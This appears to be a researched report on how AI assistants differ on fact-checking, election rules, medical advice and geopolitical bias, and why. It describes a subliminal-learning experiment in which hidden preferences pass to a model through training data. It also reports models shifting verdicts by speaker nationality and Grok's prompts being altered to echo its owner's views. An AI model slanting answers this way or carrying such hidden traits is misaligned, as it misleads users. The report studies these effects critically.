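The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 in 76% of answers, so high confidence from one model is weak evidence that the others would agree. The lowest rating among all five models is a much better indicator of agreement. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3% of the 451 claims where every model gave a 9 or 10, compared with 54% of the 149 claims where at least one model gave 6 or less.

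Someone who uses only one assistant can't use this test. The confidence ratings are also hard to compare across models, because Gemini rated its confidence at 10 on 69% of claims and Claude did so on 18%. The models agreed less on confidence (alpha of 0.44) than on verdicts (0.77).

### How far to trust the 63%

Lenz runs a fact-checking service, so it stands to benefit from the finding that no single model is enough. But it published the claims, the verdicts and its code, so anyone can check its counts. The study's design raises larger problems than this conflict of interest.

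No one has established the correct verdicts, so the data measure consistency, not accuracy. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that at least one model must still be wrong on 63% of claims, because only one verdict can be the best one. This seems too strong, since a model that answers "mostly true" where "true" would be slightly better has hardly misled anyone. The argument is much stronger for the 109 claims on which models certainly gave verdicts on opposite sides of "mixed", though a few of these, such as one about collectivist themes in a pop star's songs, may have no definite answer.

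The researchers also did not let the models abstain, because a refusal gives the user no result and some models refuse more readily than others. But "I could not find out" would have been the right answer to some of the obscure claims, and forced choices can exaggerate the gap between models here, as they do in political tests.

Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the apparent disagreement between models must be variation that a single model would show if asked again. Claude Fable 5 also returned no valid output for 145 claims, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered almost all of these instead, so the figures for Claude describe a mixture of two models. For these reasons, the 63% figure probably overstates how often the models really differ about the facts.

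### The same statement from a different speaker

Lenz gave its models claims without saying who made them, but people often ask about something a particular person said. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether attribution changes how models rate a statement. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements. Every model then rated how much it agreed with every statement, as a percentage, under ten conditions. One condition named no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

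When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge, and mostly around 95%. Labelling a statement as the work of a language model changed the averages by less than one percentage point. Labelling it as the view of "a person from China" lowered them for all four models, with the largest drops on politics and international relations.

| Model judging | Change when the source is "an LLM", all topics | Change when the source is "a person from China", politics and international relations |
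|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.5 points | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −0.3 points | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −0.9 points | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.6 points | −2.6 points |

The models' explanations suggest that they were judging whether the statement suited the speaker. DeepSeek gave a defence of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly gave a case for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system.

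Because some models reacted to the label much more strongly than others, adding a label can make models disagree about text they agree on when it is unlabelled. Two people who use different assistants to check the same remark by a foreign official may therefore get answers that differ more than the results for Lenz's unlabelled claims would suggest.

Germani and Spitale conclude that models show little ideological polarization among themselves. The 90% figure is weak support for this, because it measures how strongly a model agrees with a statement, not how often two models reach the same verdict. On healthcare, o3-mini wrote in favour of a public-private hybrid, DeepSeek of regulated competition among several insurers, and Grok and Mistral of a single public payer, yet average agreement stayed above 85% for every pairing. Two models that both approve of several reasonable-sounding proposals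 may still pick different ones when they have to choose. On Taiwan, DeepSeek's agreement with Grok's statements was only 56%, compared with 92% for its own, even when no source was named. The four models tested are also well out of date.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Some questions have an official answer, which makes it possible to count errors. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file can fix the problem after Election Day. In 2026, voters had five calendar days after the November 3 election, until Sunday, November 8. The older rule for federal elections allowed five business days, which would have meant Tuesday, November 10. If one assistant gives the new rule and another gives the old one, the second assistant is wrong, and a voter who follows it may be two days late. Asking both assistants helps here only if the conflict leads the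 voter to check the official website.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put this question and many others to six models in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They chose ten states, partly because voting rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state, they asked 15 ordinary voting questions in English and Spanish, and analysts compared the responses with official sources.

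| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Across the six models, 16% of the English answers were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. About 6% were outdated and another 6% were wrong, so roughly one answer in eight could have seriously misled someone. DeepSeek had the highest share of outdated English answers, at 20%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

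Every model except Gemini gave the old rule for the Arizona deadline at least once. In Pennsylvania, each of the six models said in at least one language that a mail ballot could be rejected solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter who checked several assistants could easily have gotten the same wrong answer from all of them. The models differed widely in North Carolina, where the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 27% for the worst model to 87% for the best. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models made errors about Arizona because they all lacked current, easily found information, while the spread in North Carolina reflects differences in ability. That seems plausible, though they asked each question only once.

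A single model could also be inconsistent from one question to the next. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about the digits, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits in 9 of 36 answers and explained the fallback in only 4 of those 9.

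The results are for June, and five of the six models ran through developer interfaces, without the election safeguards that companies may add to their products. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that, starting in the autumn, ChatGPT would show voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when Americans asked about voting. ChatGPT users in October may therefore have received better answers than the tested model gave.

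Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher error rate from Forum AI's study of four chatbots, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of those answers failed, but that figure includes bias and poor choice of sources. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI responses from late 2025 and early 2026 and noted improvements, but the assistants still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

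The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Forum AI used different questions and standards for an error, so it is hard to say which error rate is typical. Accuracy does seem to have improved since early 2024, when testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the answers from five models inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message.

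### Disputed claims that fact-checkers have covered

Models were more reliable on heated claims about elections than on routine procedures. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked five leading questions per state, based on false or misleading claims about matters such as voter fraud and voting machines. The six models rejected the claim in 91% of the English answers and affirmed it in about 1%. The rest were mostly ambiguous answers from Muse Spark and Gemini. The models were weakest on vaguer concerns. For example, only Grok refuted the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

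The researchers attribute the high rates to extensive news coverage and fact-checking of past fraud claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) fits that explanation. It reports that chatbots mostly pushed back against known false narratives and did better than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

In a larger test, models' accuracy depended heavily on the evidence available to them. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes how a team led by Matthew DeVerna asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Without outside sources, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each rating equal weight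 and has a maximum of 1. Extra reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's often failed to find anything useful. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

The jump is less impressive than it looks, since a summary of PolitiFact's article nearly states the answer. But it suggests that models given the same fact-check will tend to agree, whatever their other differences, because they repeat its verdict.

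### Breaking news

In the first hours of a news story, there is usually no fact-check for AI models to repeat. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking models about viral claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. It tested three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards.

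Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked in total, so its counts cannot be converted into error rates, but its list shows which models made the same mistakes. Of the 33 cases from before publication, Full Fact lists only one model as wrong in 16 and all five in none. Grok appears in 23 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Checking a second assistant would therefore often have exposed the mistake, but far from always. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

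Sometimes the models were wrong in different ways. Full Fact asked them about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan against the political party Reform UK. Grok described it as a real photograph, Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT as a car boot sale.

Once the fact-checks were online, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok replaced one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with another, that he was not the mayor.

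OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. The objection about links is serious because a model that cannot open a post may be guessing at its contents. X did not respond about Grok. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them, though by then the website could draw on Full Fact's own articles.

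## How much does medical advice vary from one AI model to another?

The five models in *Beyond Benchmarks* disagreed more about health than about any other subject. They labelled claims true or false, but people also ask assistants for advice, such as whether to vaccinate a child, have an operation or go to hospital. On these questions, models mostly agree where the evidence is settled and differ more where doctors disagree.

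There is little direct evidence of how much medical advice varies between AI models. Most medical studies score each model against experts and don't report how often two models agree, and the same scores are consistent with very different levels of agreement. If two models each give the expert answer to 80 of 100 questions, they may have missed the same 20 questions or a completely different 20. In the second case, they differ on 40 questions.

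### Settled evidence

In October 2026, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT whether the measles vaccine can cause autism, and it answered that the best available evidence shows it does not (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). When the testers asked for papers on the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT offered to separate real side effects from retracted findings but listed no papers. The test was informal and covered only one assistant. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* covers several, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and none of them opposed vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

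Assistants can agree on the verdict and still get details wrong. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten vaccine questions each, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The researchers rated 22% of the answers problematic, epocrates reports, even though vaccines were among the chatbots' best subjects. The models tested are now nearly two years old.

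In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to state that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, although the evidence had not changed. Eleven months later, ChatGPT still denied a link in the same test in which it cited the CDC on how many measles vaccine doses a child needs, so it evidently does not just repeat the CDC.

### Questions on which clinicians differ

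Many medical decisions have no single right answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built 50 such cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and discharging them. They ran each case ten times on each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had 25 US physicians each decide every case once.

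In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model, however, gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was just as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. When the models were free to decline, about 99% of answers still recommended one option, so being forced to choose did not cause this consistency.

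Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and fairness. Models differed from one another about as much as physicians did. The average distance between two sets of priorities, where 0 means identical, was 0.100 for pairs of models and 0.114 for pairs of physicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing an assistant may therefore be somewhat like choosing a doctor, except that an assistant advises millions of people. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and two other models gave the patient's wishes a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

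The exact weights are unreliable. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians. The models' written explanations usually mentioned considerations on both sides, so a patient who read the whole answer would often learn that the decision was hard.

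*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) found a similar firmness in older models. Seven models from 2025 took a survey that 137 doctors had taken in 2017, about which preventive services to raise with a patient when time is short. The models played doctors with the same mix of backgrounds as the real ones. They matched the real doctors 94% of the time where those doctors largely agreed, but reproduced the split only 21% of the time where the doctors were divided. In these divided cases, 38% of the real doctors would have prioritised advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with 9% of the simulated ones.

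*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compares advice from four chatbots with that of an expert panel in 40 scenarios. ChatGPT matched the majority of the experts in 33, Claude in 27, Copilot in 17 and Gemini in 15. ChatGPT and Gemini must have given different advice in at least 18 scenarios. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, so not all mismatches are mistakes.

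Wording can create or remove such differences. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether to treat or only monitor brain aneurysms that had not burst. Compared with a hospital's specialist team, ChatGPT leaned towards treatment regardless of phrasing, and Claude showed no clear lean. Gemini leaned towards treatment when the patient was described in the third person, but not when the patient appeared to be writing. Whether Gemini and Claude appear to lean differently could therefore depend on who seems to be asking.

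*Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* (Agharia, Soroush and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to report agreement between models. On 97 multiple-choice orthopaedic questions, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.68 between Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.5 between ChatGPT-5 and each of them. But the calculation seems to record only whether each model picked the clinicians' most popular answer, so two models that picked different unpopular answers would count as agreeing.

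Medical bodies give different advice on when to start screening and how often to repeat it. For breast cancer, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent expert panel, recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, while the American Cancer Society has advised yearly mammograms from 45, with the option of starting at 40. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared models' responses with all 142 of the task force's recommendations on screening and other preventive care. Among the ten models in the 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest agreement with the task force at 88%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 81%. Meta's older Llama 4 Scout had the lowest at 50%. Claude matched at least 48 recommendations that Llama did not.

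The models did worst where the task force finds too little evidence to recommend for or against a service. They matched its finding of insufficient evidence 41% of the time, compared with 93% for its strongest recommendations. People who rely on the models may therefore not learn that these questions are open.

Much of the mismatch came from vagueness. An AI judge classed 85% of the answers as equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for information. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a grade on the task force's scale, the best model matched 94% of the time, so at least some models can apparently reproduce the official position more accurately than their ordinary answers suggest. The same AI judge decided what counted as a match, and it may have treated a cautious "yes" from one model differently from a plain "yes" from another.

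### When official bodies contradict each other

For years, an AI assistant could answer most questions about childhood vaccines by repeating the CDC's schedule, because the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US children's doctors, gave much the same advice. Their advice began to differ in 2025. CBS News reports that in December of that year, the CDC's advisory panel voted to delay the first hepatitis B dose from within a day of birth, the practice for over 30 years, to two months of age for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

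In January 2026, the CDC cut its list of universal childhood vaccine recommendations to 11 diseases. For rotavirus, COVID-19, influenza, meningococcal disease, hepatitis A and hepatitis B, it told parents to consult a doctor first, according to Axios' *Doctors offer rival childhood vaccine schedule to Trump administration's* (2026). The health department said the change brought the US into line with other countries. The American Academy of Pediatrics objected that the change was not based on new scientific evidence and kept recommending the fuller schedule. AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* reports that this schedule covers 18 diseases and had the support of 12 other national health organisations and 28 states. By August, many paediatricians said they could no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, according to Brown's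 *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026).

Suppose a parent asks whether a baby needs the rotavirus vaccine. Under the January guidance, the AAP says yes and the CDC says to talk to a doctor. An assistant can follow one body or report both. If it reports both, it must also decide whether to say that most of the medical organisations that have taken a position support the AAP. Leaving this out would suggest that the profession is evenly divided, but including it may look like taking sides against the government.

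On these six vaccines, "ask your doctor" was the CDC's position, so it wasn't a neutral answer. Models send people to a doctor so often that they could side with the CDC without anyone having chosen that. A model trained before 2026 could make a different mistake by presenting the old schedule, which agrees with the AAP's advice, as the CDC's current advice.

An AI model's medical advice can depend on which sources it is set up to use. In September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises answers "only from official government sources" and cites the CDC and other federal agencies on health questions (Gounder, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). A parent who uses it may get different advice than one whose assistant draws on the AAP, even if both assistants repeat their sources correctly.

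No published test seems to compare how the main assistants handle this split. The Pennsylvania test does not show this, because it concerned the measles vaccine, which the CDC and the AAP both recommend. A good test would cover the six vaccines on which the two bodies differ and record which body each assistant follows and whether it mentions the disagreement.

### How urgently to seek care

If AI assistants disagree about whether someone should go to hospital tonight or wait a week, the difference could be fatal. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, asked in July 2026 through the websites that ordinary users see. Doctors graded the answers without knowing which assistant had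 written them. An answer passed if it was accurate and safe, named the essential warning signs and did not understate the urgency.

Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the assistants agreed, but it can be calculated from their statistics. They compared the pass rates using Cochran's Q test, whose result depends only on each assistant's total passes and the number of split questions, meaning those that at least one assistant passed and at least one failed. With totals of 132, 122 and 111 passes, Q is 662 divided by the number of split questions. They report a Q of 22.07, so there were 30 split questions. The same calculation gives the number at each level of urgency.

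| Care needed | ChatGPT-5.5 passed | Gemini 3.5 Flash passed | Grok 4.1 passed | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visit or care at home | 96% | 92% | 88% | 5 of 50 |
| Same day to within 72 hours | 90% | 84% | 76% | 8 of 50 |
| Emergency | 78% | 68% | 58% | 17 of 50 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok disagreed on a third of the 50 emergencies but only a tenth of the routine questions. ChatGPT recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of the emergencies, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%. All three gave unacceptable answers in at least five of the emergencies, so asking a second assistant would not have helped in those cases.

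Some of this variation arises because the same assistant can answer a question differently when asked again. On average, for 13% of questions, one of two assistants gave a passing answer and the other did not. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the questions about ten days later, ChatGPT's answer changed enough to alter what a patient might do in 6% of cases, Gemini's in 11% and Grok's in 15%. These measures are not quite the same, because two passing answers can still recommend different treatment. But a patient who gets conflicting advice from two assistants might well have got it by asking one of them twice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) similarly found that two runs of the same model differed about 10% of the time on messages from patients at a Chinese hospital.

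Models differ more on whether they have enough information to answer. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), three models received clinical cases with incomplete evidence and could decide, ask for more information or defer. GPT and Gemini chose different actions 33.5% of the time, and GPT and the Chinese model Qwen 61.5%. Part of the gap arises because the models used the three options at clearly different rates overall.

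### What happens when people describe their own symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

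| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. They identified the condition at least 60 percentage points less often than the models did when given the scenario directly. That gap is far larger than the 14 points between the best and worst assistants in the test by Xiao and colleagues. They chose the right level of care at least 12 points less often than the models, which is closer to the gap between assistants. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored different things.

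A written scenario contains the details that matter, but a worried person may not know which details to mention. Someone who types "bad headache since this morning" may leave out that it reached full strength within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Two assistants given this detail are likely to recommend emergency care, while a single assistant may give very different advice depending on whether the user mentions it. In the trial, small changes in wording or emphasis often led to dramatically different advice, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

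The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that users often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong answers (Nature Asia, 2026).

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. But better medical knowledge might not fix the problem, because the old models already identified the conditions almost every time when they had the full scenario. A model that asks about the missing detail would help. The test by Xiao and colleagues cannot show whether newer assistants do this well, because the researchers scored only the first reply and never answered an assistant's questions.

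## What makes models differ, and what makes them alike?

Companies build a model in stages. They first train it to continue passages from a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, they teach it to answer people, using sample answers and ratings of its output. To turn the model into an assistant, they add a *system prompt* (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and usually a search tool. Models seem to be most alike after the first stage, and most of the differences that researchers have traced to a cause come from later stages. Companies disclose little about any stage, so the best evidence comes from models whose makers publish several versions and from cases where a company changed only one part.

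### Overlapping text and borrowed answers

Developers in different countries train on many of the same web pages. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, notes that an early DeepSeek model learned from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. English made up 46% of the documents and Chinese less than 6%. A model from a Chinese company may therefore have learned from more American and British journalism than Chinese journalism.

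The audit's results fit this. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, foreign affairs, human rights and the environment. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably, and it rated Macron higher. Among countries, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral, which is French, rated Macron no higher than the others did, and Grok's high rating of Zelenskyy contradicted Elon Musk's stated views. The researchers suggest that models inherit the viewpoints of their training text. That is plausible, but they tested finished models, so they could not separate the effects of the text from those of whatever came later.

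In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". All eight tended to choose Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and Arabic when it was in Hebrew. Companies are unlikely to have trained their models for this task, so the most likely explanation is shared associations in the training text, though the experiment did not isolate this cause.

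Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, a practice called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models that it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model, R1. The Llama versions are therefore American base models further trained on a Chinese company's examples.

Training a model on another model's outputs can pass on preferences that the text doesn't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models, so opinions probably spread between different companies'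 models mainly through text that states them. Companies rarely say whose outputs they trained on, so it is unknown how much of the similarity among commercial assistants comes from distillation.

### Post-training

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base models with the finished versions the same companies released. They used seven small open models, four of them Chinese. In a typical scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which country acted *less* justifiably. Their main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preference usually reversed when the question was reversed, as a real preference should.

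The scores measure each model's favour toward China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Model | Maker | Score after post-training | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba (China) | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan (China) | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu (China) | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI (China) | −0.72 | −0.25 |
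| Llama 3 | Meta (US) | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 | Google (US) | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral (France) | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15. The seventh, GLM's, scored −1.47, but it may already have included some post-training. The finished models ranged from −2.77 to +2.91. Post-training accounts for nearly all of the slant this test detected in Qwen.

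The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Most of the spread comes from Qwen and Mistral, and the Mistral figure is unreliable because that model put only 9% of its probability on the permitted answers in English. The other five finished models are within about 1.2 points of one another. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their maker's country, but a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. Base models may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal, because they haven't yet been trained to answer questions.

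Qwen's score of +2.91 in favour of China comes from answers it gave without explaining itself first. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen picked China's side barely more often than the other side. Its underlying probabilities still favoured China, but the score fell to +0.84. A user who asked for reasons would see much less of this preference.

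Among invented countries, Qwen favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and ranked Bretherland, which sounds English, last. What it learned therefore does not seem to be a set of facts about China. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible cut its preference by roughly half. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues likewise found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) that simple debiasing instructions had only a limited effect on which country's account of a historical event a model preferred.

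None of this shows that companies intended their models to favor some countries over others. Companies post-train models to be helpful and to avoid harmful answers, and a preference between countries could be a side effect. Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training was responsible. They also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and other topics on which Chinese models are likely to differ most.

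### When the maker's country matters

Those omitted topics matter because the evidence on national origin looks contradictory. Barmettler found no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models on Swiss domestic policy, but other researchers have found clear national differences.

The broadest evidence for national differences comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, rather than to give opinions, in whichever of six languages each model supported. They then gave each description back to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They tagged the figures by what each stood for, such as human rights or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

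Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minorities and human rights, and Russian models to critics of the European Union and the United States. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably, while the Chinese models did the same for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the maker and the language differ, this comparison shows their combined effect.

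Companies from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures with progressive social values. Baidu's model was closer to China and Russia than Alibaba's was, which Buyl and colleagues link to Baidu's focus on the Chinese market. Each model graded its own descriptions, so some of these differences may come from the grading. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok at the time, but in most of the 2026 tests Grok stands apart, so a company's position in one generation of models is not a reliable guide to its position in the next.

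The 24 issues that Alali and colleagues put to nine models help explain the conflict with Switzerland. Five concern China: its treatment of minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and its artificial islands. DeepSeek took China's side on all five, against the majority of models each time, and was the only model to do so on minorities, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. On the other 19 issues, which include women's rights, Crimea and the blockade of Qatar, DeepSeek differed from the majority only once, when it backed Russia over Japan on the Kuril Islands.

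A model's country of origin seems to matter mainly on questions where that country's government has an official position. The Chinese government and DeepSeek have little reason to train a model to take a particular view of the Swiss minimum wage, so its answer will come from text and training methods that it largely shares with its competitors. A Chinese model can agree with Western models on nearly everything and still give the opposite answer on Xinjiang, and an average over a questionnaire about domestic policy cannot reveal that difference.

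The two kinds of study also measure different things. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average rating for every tag before comparing regions, which removes whatever all the models have in common. This makes differences easy to see but does not show how large they are compared with the agreement. Barmettler measured overall agreement and found a lot of it. His finding covers only Chinese and Western models, so it does not contradict the result for models from Arab countries, where the differences in social values were widest.

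### The language of the question

For some models, the language of the question influences the answer as much as the maker's country does. Changing the language worked best of all the ways Alali and colleagues tried to change a model's stance. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used. *Do language models favor their home countries?* also found that DeepSeek rated Xi higher in Chinese than in English.

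Alali and colleagues think this suggests that some bias comes from the training text, since each country's newspapers and websites favour that country's claims. Bladon and Bent's results give this some support, although they stress post-training. All seven of their base models became more favourable to China when the scenario and question were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language had no effect, all seven would move in the same direction by chance less than 2% of the time. But the Chinese versions imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, so the models may have responded to the style as well as the language.

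Post-training made the effect of language less uniform. Five of the seven finished models became more favourable to China in Chinese, and two became less so. Mistral changed most, from −2.77 to about −0.1. It also moved from disfavouring France in English to slightly favouring it in French. That looks like the influence of its French developer, but Mistral is only one model, and its measurements were the least reliable.

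### System prompts and owners

A company can change a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. The best-documented case is xAI, which changed Grok's prompt several times in 2025. Accounts of these changes include Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a report by PolitiFact, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

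| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | What Grok did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Not to name Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation | Briefly stopped naming them |
| May 14 | Added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa | Brought the subject up unprompted |
| By July 6 | To treat media viewpoints as biased and not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more political violence since 2016, a question it had declined to settle in May |
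| July 11 | Not to trust mainstream media blindly | Said there are only two genders, after saying three days earlier that there were potentially infinite ones |
| July 15 | Restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | Not reported |

xAI blamed the February change on an employee who had come from OpenAI, and called the May change unauthorised, according to The Decoder (2025). The July changes followed public complaints from Musk. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's, as WBUR (2025) reported.

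The New York Times tested the effect of the prompts more systematically. It asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the developer interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This nearly isolates the prompt's effect, provided that the underlying model stayed the same. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

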